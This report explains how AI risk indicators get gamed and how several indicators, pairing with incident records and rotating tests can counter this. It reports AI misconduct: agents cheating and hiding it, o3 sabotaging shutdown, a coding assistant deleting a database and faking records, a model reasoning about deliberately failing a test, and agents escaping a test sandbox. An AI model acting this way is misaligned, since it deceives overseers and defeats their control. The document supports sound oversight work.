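# Using several indicators, and changing them, to stop AI risk measures from being gamed

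## Why a single risk measure invites gaming

Loss of control over an AI system means, roughly, that people can no longer direct it, correct it or switch it off. Official definitions differ on how much control must be lost, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models covers any risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so an AI system that cheats to raise its score on a test arguably qualifies. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Cheating on a test doesn't meet this definition, because the people running the test can stop it.

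The stricter definition describes the catastrophe that most worries regulators, but its risk can't be measured by counting past cases. An insurer can count house fires and charge a careless landlord more next year, but a count of irreversible losses of control would come too late to be useful. For events so extreme that historical data are scarce or absent, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracing the steps that lead to the harm, much as nuclear engineers trace the event sequences that end in core damage, and estimating likelihood in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude.

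Better statistics exist for smaller failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes two studies that used tens of thousands of runs to estimate, step by step, the chance that an AI agent claims a reward too early. The same method could in principle cover more serious outcomes, but it needs data on each attempt and each outcome, which records seldom include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

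Regulators, customers and developers therefore use surrogates. A surrogate is a measurable intermediate quantity that people use in place of a harm that is too rare or comes too late to measure. An indicator is any single measured quantity that people use to judge risk, so every surrogate is an indicator. For example, the AI security company Gray Swan runs a public scoreboard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists under "loss of control" the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

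The step from cheating to loss of control is an inference. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the reasoning that dishonesty when little is at stake foreshadows worse when much is. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That result supports the direction of the inference, but it does not show how a percentage of dishonest runs translates into a probability of disaster, so the percentage could improve while the danger stays the same.

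### One developer, one number

Suppose a regulator judges an AI developer on a single indicator, the share of pre-release test runs in which the developer's AI agent covertly breaks a rule. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. In the latest round, the agent broke a rule and kept quiet about it in 40 of 1,000 runs, or 4%. The regulator wants that share to fall to 2%.

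The case is invented but draws on real tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

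The indicator counts the agent's cheating. The developer games the indicator by improving the measured value without improving what it should show, or while making that worse. The developer can honestly lower the value from 4% to 2% by building a more trustworthy agent, but there are at least three easier ways to lower it.

A single risk measure can move a developer's effort to whatever the regulator measures. If 25 of the 40 breaches come from file-handling scenarios, some weeks of training on file handling might remove 22 of them and bring the breach rate down to 1.8%. The long unsupervised jobs that no scenario covers would be as risky as before, or riskier if the developer took staff off them. This can be hard to tell apart from honest improvement, since good file-handling habits may carry over to other work, though sometimes they do not. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested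 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, the harshest of which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but what remained shifted from searching the web for solutions, which the milder warning had already explicitly forbidden, towards probing the test system. An indicator that tracked only web searches would have overstated the progress.

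A developer can also reclassify cases. Whether an agent broke a rule "covertly" if it mentioned the deletion on line 900 of its log is a matter of judgment. If the developer's own staff make such judgments, they can relabel 22 of 40 breaches as disclosed errors, tool malfunctions or invalid runs. The developer can also add 1,000 easy runs with no breaches, which turns 40 in 1,000 into 40 in 2,000. Even honest classification is difficult, because detection usually relies on human inspection or AI judges, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both can be unreliable. Kouremetis compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity exercises, which found it in 0.3% of logs, 3.4% of successful runs and 37.1% of passes. The audits covered different models and divided by different totals, so definitions do not explain all of the hundredfold spread. Still, a developer free to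 choose among such methods could report a lower rate without lying.

The third way to game a risk measure is through timing. The developer can test the agent in January without web access or long-term memory, then switch both on in March. HP did something similar with printers, which accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a software update. The company had programmed the change to start several months later, which made detection less likely. AI oversight is vulnerable to this because scrutiny declines after release. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, which found that tests before release had become sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped.

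In the 2000s, the government set a target for waiting times in English emergency departments, and some hospitals gamed it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds, and some kept patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey, 69% of patients said they had been seen in that time.

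### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two scholars described the pattern independently in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure of money whose link with national income had looked most stable. By 1975 many of those links had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015), Goodhart calls this remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Most people know the idea in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

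*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales might well predict births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear.

Goodhart also notes, as Strathern's version does not, that authorities that have set a target want to show they met it, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it. A regulator that has promised the public safer AI therefore has its own reasons to welcome a low risk figure, such as 2%, even if it was gamed.

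The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police departments solve. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the case. Burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to extra unsolved burglaries, including, in the opinion of the sociologist who studied the practice, some they had not committed. Campbell's law covers both the loss of information that Goodhart's law describes and the damage to the work being measured. For a safety measure, the damage to the work is more serious, because the developer's safety team ends up working to score well on the test rather than to reduce risk.

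### How a stand-in comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. They use "proxy" for any measurable stand-in.

The simplest kind of failure is called regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scorers partly selects for error. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of its agent, each with a true breach rate of 4%, and tests each over 1,000 runs. Chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.6 percentage points, so the best of the ten will show roughly 3%, even though it is no safer than the other nine. This happens without any cheating, and with any imperfect measure.

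In the extremal case, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. A wind gauge that is accurate up to its design limit may read too low in a storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the problem to extrapolation and notes that it is harder to foresee than the regressional kind, because the change can be abrupt. If honesty in tests predicts honesty in use among agents that cheat in a tenth of runs, it might not do so for an agent whose trainers have reduced its cheating to one run in a thousand.

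Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but a system that selects for length then gets longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Another is an AI developer that reclassifies breaches or chooses when to run tests to make its risk look lower.

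How much harm follows depends on the measure's errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and ask what happens to G among cases in which M exceeds a rising threshold m. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with variances a and b, where a is larger than b, the average of G approaches a/(a+b) times m. If a is three times b, three quarters of each gain in the measure is a gain in the goal. But the correlation between M and G among these top scorers shrinks to zero, so the measure can still be used to find good candidates but not to rank them, a case the paper calls benign. In another of their examples, extreme errors are far more likely than extreme quality, and large errors go together with low quality. Raising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. They leave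 the question of which kind of error is common in practice to empirical work.

### When the model reacts to the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes more cases of people gaming a test, including the Volkswagen diesels whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. It also describes cases in which nobody intended to deceive. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to keep out fast replicators, so they checked the replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

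AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that current language models can recognise a test and change their behaviour accordingly. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, on a biology test where a high score would have blocked its release. The reasoning begins with a plan to give some deliberately wrong answers. It then treats the exercise as probably a test of ethics, and the model submits correct answers.

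A clean test record is much weaker evidence of safety if the AI itself can game the tests. Suppose, as Kovařík and colleagues do, that an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not want, and that a misaligned AI misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 tests without a breach, the chance that it is misaligned is below 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned AI would pass them all only about 0.004% of the time. But if a misaligned AI can tell tests from real use and behaves well in every test, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, and the chance stays at 50%. An honest developer could then report a 0% breach rate, and a regulator who watches only for developers' tricks would miss the problem.

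### Kinds of indicator, and three defences

The share of rule-breaking test runs is a leading indicator, which measures a condition that comes before a failure. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened. There are already AI incidents to count. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Incident counts record real events, but they come late and miss anything that goes unreported, whereas test results arrive in time to act on but may predict nothing.

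Two indicators are independent to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Two sets of tests that rely on the same AI judge will tend to miss the same breaches, while a set of tests and a file of customer complaints probably will not. Values from different years or developers are comparable if they were measured the same way. A fall in the breach rate from 4% to 2% is evidence of progress only if the scenarios, the rules and the judging stayed the same. A measure that stays the same is also the easiest to prepare for, and much of the difficulty in designing risk measures comes from wanting indicators to be both independent and comparable.

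*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists ways to reduce the effects of both laws, including using several metrics, keeping them secret, randomising them and choosing them after the fact. Three defences for AI risk measures are based on related ideas.

An indicator portfolio is a set of indicators with different weaknesses that the regulator considers together. The regulator might judge the developer in the example on covert rule-breaking, the share of the agent's mistakes that human reviewers catch, and how often outside attackers get past its safeguards. Ideally, a trick that makes one indicator look better leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse.

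Pairing puts a leading indicator, such as the developer's test results, next to a lagging one, such as a record of incidents after release. The regulator would read both and ask questions if the test results kept improving while the incident record did not.

Rotation means changing the quantities measured, the test questions or the weights in a way the developer cannot predict. A regulator could pick each year's scenarios at random from a large private pool, or pick the weights at random after the runs. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which hides the questions but does not necessarily change them. The aim of rotation is to make developers attend to all behaviours because they cannot tell which will count. However, a score of 4% last year and 2% this year may then no longer measure the same thing.

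## What has been proposed for AI developers

Researchers and policy groups have proposed versions of all three defences for AI developers, but seldom together. The proposals that deal most directly with loss of control combine several indicators or link one indicator to another. Proposals to hide or change the tests come mostly from people who study metrics and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Nearly all of this work relies on argument and examples from other fields rather than trials on AI developers.

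### Seven warning signs and a scale of levels

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a warning system for loss of control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method that American intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War. The analysts decided in advance which events would come before an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watched for them. The institute drew its list of warning signs for AI from four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts in 2025, and from interviews and two simulated crises.

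The list has seven entries. The institute calls them indicators, although each is a kind of behaviour and not a measured quantity:

- scheming: covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or human operators, or coordinating with other AI systems, to get around controls
- deception: creating false beliefs in people by misstatement or omission
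- self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or data beyond set limits
- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training
- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour after release

The institute calls a documented case an "indication". For example, the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials, which the institute classifies as self-preserving behaviour.

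Indications then determine a level from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has observed any, and at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators converging in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5 the control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. The scale therefore combines leading indicators (test findings) with lagging ones (incidents), and the higher levels depend mostly on incidents.

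Counting converging indicators is useful only if each adds separate evidence, and one of the institute's own cases suggests they may not. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The institute classes this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, but a single cover-up satisfies all three definitions because each includes some form of hiding things from people.

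The case is also hard to place on the scale. It had three indicators as well as concealment and real damage, all marks of level 4, yet the institute describes it as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not make clear whether three indicators alone are enough for level 4, and they take no position on today's level.

Developers can game the scale. It does not define words such as "widespread" and "sporadic" numerically, so a developer can argue for the lower level. A developer that monitors its agents loosely after release will also find fewer incidents, which may keep its level low. The institute's working group warns that one-off testing will not be enough for the next generation of models and calls for continuous monitoring after release. That would help most if someone other than the developer could see the logs.

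The institute published all seven indicators and does not propose to vary them. A stable list makes it easier to compare levels from year to year, but the institute acknowledges that the list may miss dangers nobody has foreseen.

### Linking danger to safeguards

A regulator cannot tell from a warning level what a particular developer must do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a scheme adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which uses two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators are measurable proxies for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark. Key control indicators are measurable proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get past a model's restrictions. When a model reaches a threshold on the risk indicator, the developer must meet a matching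 threshold on the control indicator or pause development until it can.

Campos and colleagues give an example using Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60% on it, the developer must maintain a specified level of security against theft of the model, so that the yearly chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays below 1%. The numbers are fictional, and Campos and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish such links between scores, security and risk with present methods. They suggest surveying experts, for example by asking which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

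The scheme has three quantities: the risk that society will tolerate, the risk threshold and the control threshold. Fixing any two determines the third. Suppose the invented developer's agent does 100,000 jobs a year, covertly breaks a rule in 4% of them, and human reviewers catch 90% of the breaches. That leaves 400 uncaught breaches a year. If the regulator tolerates 200, the developer must raise the catch rate to 95% or lower the breach rate to 2%.

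By the same arithmetic, gaming one indicator can loosen the threshold for the other. If the developer relabels 22 of its 40 test breaches, the measured breach rate falls to 1.8% while the true rate stays at 4%. The required catch rate then drops to about 89%, which would leave about 444 breaches a year uncaught, more than twice what the regulator tolerates. Linking the thresholds of a danger indicator and a safeguard indicator therefore does not make one a check on the other, even though they measure different things.

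Thresholds can also become targets. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could. An AI developer might likewise stop at 59% on Cybench to stay below a threshold, or test its model half-heartedly so that it appears to score 59%. Campos and colleagues want tests to estimate the upper bound of a model's abilities, with as much effort as a real attacker would make. They also want outsiders to vet the methods and run their own tests, and they want tests repeated at fixed intervals and as training compute grows.

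Campos and colleagues also want the control indicator to summarise the combined effect of many safeguards in a single number, which is convenient but again gives the developer one number to improve. They want some indicators that the developer does not produce, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. After release, developers would track real incidents through usage logs, as a lagging indicator alongside the leading ones. Enough AI-caused cyber incidents could trigger new safeguards even if earlier tests had looked reassuring.

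For loss of control, developers largely lack half of the pair, the positive evidence they need that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no process that gave strong assurance of this for language models. One indicator they suggested is the percentage of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. A year later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus in the field.

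### What companies have committed to

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using the scheme of Campos and colleagues. They turned the scheme into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One area, risk analysis and evaluation, covers risk tolerances, indicators and thresholds.

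| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54% overall, so some low scores reflect choices that companies could change. It would score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet.

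Few companies attached numbers to their indicators. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI set one of the few numerical thresholds. For AI that improves itself, it specified an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

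Companies defined their safeguards even more vaguely, and none scored above 10% for numerical targets on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum 1% success rate for attempts to bypass them. None scored above 50% for showing that its linked thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, and six scored 10% or less. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and set no criteria for acceptable risk alongside them.

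These scores have their own weaknesses. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, also produced the scheme that supplies the criteria, and it discloses that it helped G42 write the framework that came third. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. xAI, for example, had promised to publish test results but released Grok 4 without the usual documentation. A company could therefore game the assessment by writing a better document. The rankings also depend on which evidence is used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which uses a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

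Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so that they can track companies over time. Their assessment covers only a company's framework, whereas SaferAI's earlier assessment, in 2024, covered all of the company's public documents. The narrower scope created a series break, a point after which new values cannot be compared directly with old ones.

The fixed method did expose changes in what companies promised. In one version of Google DeepMind's framework, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version referred only to acceleration "from historical rates". It also merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one and removed a list of evidence to monitor after release, which had included incidents of misuse. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which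 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them.

Such revisions may correct badly chosen thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly tell a correction from a retreat when a company publishes no change log and no reasons. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, in February 2026, it published long explanations, so critics could at least judge its reasons. Anthropic's 34% applies to the earlier version. None of these changes counts as rotation, because the developers changed their own measures, sometimes after the results were in.

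California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a violation. This could deter developers from breaking their promises, but it could also lead them to make vaguer ones.

According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. For each risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers that sign the code run model evaluations, gather information that does not depend on the model, model and estimate the risk, and monitor the model after release. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before they go ahead.

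The chapter also covers a legal duty to track and report serious incidents, which is listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Together these requirements produce both leading and lagging evidence. They can be gamed mainly because the developer judges whether its own risks are acceptable. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a sample company framework built around the code, with sections on independent external evaluators and on updating reports about a model. Outside evaluators would make this kind of gaming harder.

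### Separate measures that expire

A warning level and a percentage score both reduce many observations to one result. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, argue against this because a single score hides trade-offs. The score may stay the same when a model becomes safer but its decisions become harder to understand. They propose several measures that constrain one another, each covering one dimension. For example, an automated hiring system might have one measure for how well it identifies suitable candidates, another for whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and a third for whether it performs as well in new settings. If a company improved the first by neglecting equal selection rates, the second would show the problem.

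Gasser and colleagues accept that people still have to weigh separate measures against one another. If a developer's breach rate improves while its reviewers catch fewer mistakes, the regulator has no total score to show whether this year was better than last. Manheim argues that separate metrics are hard to compare or reward, while combined ones are complicated. Complexity makes gaming harder for the people being assessed, but also harder for the designers to spot.

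Gasser and colleagues also expect every measure to wear out. They list four signs of this:

- sudden saturation, the state in which nearly everyone scores at the top and the measure no longer separates good from bad
- a narrowing spread of scores among the leading systems
- benchmark gains that do not match outcomes in real use
- evidence that test material has leaked into training, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with several benchmarks for GPT-4

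One proposal is a sunset clause, under which a benchmark expires unless someone periodically confirms that it still measures what it is meant to. The same proposal calls for independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives. The Hubble Space Telescope shows why independence matters. Before launch, engineers tested its main mirror with badly calibrated instruments and had no effective independent cross-check, so they approved a mirror that produced blurred images.

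A sunset clause is a weaker defence than rotation if everyone knows the expiry date, because a developer can train for the benchmark until then. It also ends a series of results whenever a benchmark fails its review. For loss of control, the review itself is the larger difficulty, because there are no past catastrophes to check a test against. A regulator would have to use smaller incidents instead, and would again be relying on a surrogate.

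### Secret and unpredictable measures

Manheim's catalogue of defences lists the ways to make a measure unpredictable separately because each has a different drawback. A secret metric works best when people understand the goal but not how it will be measured. People can gradually work out the metric by seeing who gets rewarded, so Manheim recommends using it once and then changing it. Officials may also leak it, especially if their own reputations depend on good results, as they do at a regulator that has promised safer AI.

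Choosing the metric afterwards lets the assessor penalise gaming that has already taken place, but it also lets the assessor favour a friend or justify a decision already made. Manheim would limit the choice to part of the metric, such as the weights on indicators that everyone already knows, and have someone without a direct stake make it. Choosing afterwards also delays feedback, which weakens the incentive to improve.

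Randomisation can remove the assessor's discretion. A regulator could announce in January that it will judge developers on five known indicators and draw the weights by lot in December. A developer would then gain less from perfecting one indicator, since it might count for little. Manheim rates randomisation as good protection against corruption but poor on simplicity and fairness. Random weights also match the real goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and a developer that did badly because of the draw would have reason to complain. These judgements are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

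In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answers and the rules for turning answers into a score. The design is the account of what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so.

Their argument for private content draws partly on economic models in which some opacity reduces gaming, and partly on signs that models memorise test questions. In one informal check, GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming competition site and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but the gap is hard to explain by skill alone. Hidden questions can still leak, because anyone who tests a commercial model must send each question to the company that runs it, which could store it and train on it. Truong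 and colleagues therefore want benchmark owners to rotate hidden questions, generate new ones or limit repeated exposure.

The proposal is modeled on the SAT, the American college admission test. The test's owner keeps current questions secret but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Specialists monitor whether results stay statistically consistent from one sitting to the next. Questions can therefore change while results remain comparable over time, though this takes continual work.

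Two AI examples show how the arrangement can fail. Scale AI keeps the questions of its SEAL benchmarks private, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results or study the errors. The company sells training data to firms whose models it may test. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous chatbots, constantly receives new questions, but its scoring formula is public and fixed. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its LLaMA-4 model there and published only the best result. Such selection would inflate a company's score even if its models had never seen the questions.

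Private questions protect mainly against memorised answers. They help little against a model that can tell tests from real use, because a new question can still look like a test. To test for loss-of-control risks, a regulator would probably also have to vary the setting, for example by drawing some cases from ordinary use.

The table sets out which defences each proposal includes and what each means for comparison over time.

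| Proposal | Several indicators | Tests paired with incidents | Secrecy or rotation | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Seven kinds of behaviour | Yes, on one scale | No | Stable list, but levels lack numbers |
| Campos and colleagues | Risk and control indicators with linked thresholds | Incident tracking after release | No | Thresholds may change after new findings |
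| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria for written commitments | Criteria include monitoring after release | No | Fixed method, after an earlier change of scope |
| Code of practice, European Commission | Several kinds of evidence for each risk | Yes | Not among the steps of analysis | Depends on the tests that developers use |
| Gasser and colleagues, Issues in Science and Technology | Separate measures with no total | Benchmark gains checked against real outcomes | Expiry unless revalidated | Series ends when a benchmark expires |
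| Manheim | Yes | Not specifically | Secret metrics, random weights, weights chosen afterwards | Hard when metrics stay separate |
| Truong and colleagues | Not the focus | No | Private, changing content with public design | Needs continual statistical checks, as with the SAT |

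## Theory: how much several partly independent indicators help

Most of the proposals for AI developers rely on several indicators. How much the extra indicators help depends mainly on how much their errors overlap, so ten indicators with the same errors are hardly better than one.

### Averaging indicators with related errors

Suppose the regulator converts its J indicators to a common scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a safer agent, and averages them. Each score equals the agent's true safety plus an error. Assume the errors average zero over many agents and have the same variance, σ², for every indicator. Let r be the correlation between two indicators' errors, averaged over all pairs of indicators. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the indicators always have the same error.

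The variance of the average comes from adding the J variances and the J(J−1) covariances, each of which averages rσ², and dividing by J²:

variance of the average = (Jσ² + J(J−1)rσ²) / J² = σ² × (1/J + r(J−1)/J)

As the regulator adds indicators, 1/J shrinks towards zero but the other term approaches r. This remainder is common-mode error, which all the indicators share, so averaging does not remove it.

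Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of indicators, J/(1 + (J−1)r), which is how many independent indicators would reduce the error as much as the J correlated ones. With r = 0.3, three indicators count as 3/1.6, or about 1.9, and ten count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7. However many indicators are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Survey statisticians have long made a similar correction for respondents who resemble one another, such as neighbours. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to panels of AI judges.

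| Average correlation of errors | Three indicators count as | Ten count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If a single indicator is typically off by 10 points, the average of three independent ones is off by about 5.8. If the indicators' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of three is off by 7.3 and the average of ten by 6.1. A regulator therefore gains more from finding a few dissimilar indicators than from collecting many similar ones. For example, averaging three indicators with a correlation of 0.1 is as accurate as averaging seven with a correlation of 0.3.

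There are reasons to expect high correlations when AI models do the judging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research finding that different models' errors grew more correlated as the models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. In Afrin and Shihab's own audit, four judges counted as about 1.5 independent ones.

The indicators' errors can also be negatively correlated. If a trick that raises one score lowers another, the errors partly cancel, and the average is more accurate than an average of independent indicators. For example, an agent that refuses most jobs will break few rules but score lower for finishing work.

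A developer can offset some of the benefit of averaging indicators by testing many versions of its agent and submitting the one that scores best. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the averaged error and K is the number of versions. With one indicator that is typically off by 10 points, this limit is about 21 points for ten versions. Averaging three indicators with r = 0.3 lowers it to about 16, but testing 75 versions raises it back to about 21. The actual overstatement is usually smaller, but a regulator that wants the full benefit of using several indicators would have to limit the number of attempts or at least learn how many there were.

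### When one trick works on every indicator

The averaging formula describes accidental errors. A developer that games its indicators chooses the errors, so the regulator needs to know how likely the developer is to game all of them undetected.

If the developer has a 0.3 chance of gaming each of three indicators unnoticed, and these chances are independent, it has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 chance of gaming all three unnoticed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proves a related result for AI assistants that report on their own work. The share of claimed successes that are false cannot exceed the product of each independent check's chance of missing a false claim. The proof assumes that a detected false claim brings no profit and that one failed check is enough to reject a claim. A regulator doesn't get this protection if it lets two good scores outweigh one indicator that it caught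 the developer gaming.

Independence matters even more as the number of defences grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic for ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, they fail together about once in a hundred cases, as often as two independent techniques would.

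Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this problem. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, split the failure rate of a component into a part of its own and a part due to a common cause that makes all the components fail. The Greek letter beta (β) stands for the common part as a fraction of the whole. The same split works approximately for the chance of gaming an indicator. With a chance of 0.3 and β = 0.2, one shared weakness accounts for 0.06 and each indicator's own weaknesses for 0.24. The developer succeeds if it exploits the shared weakness or if it beats all three indicators separately:

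0.06 + 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07

This chance of 0.074 is almost three times the figure for independent indicators, and most of it comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth indicator with the same weakness would lower the chance only to 0.063, whereas halving the shared part, from a fifth to a tenth, would lower it to 0.05.

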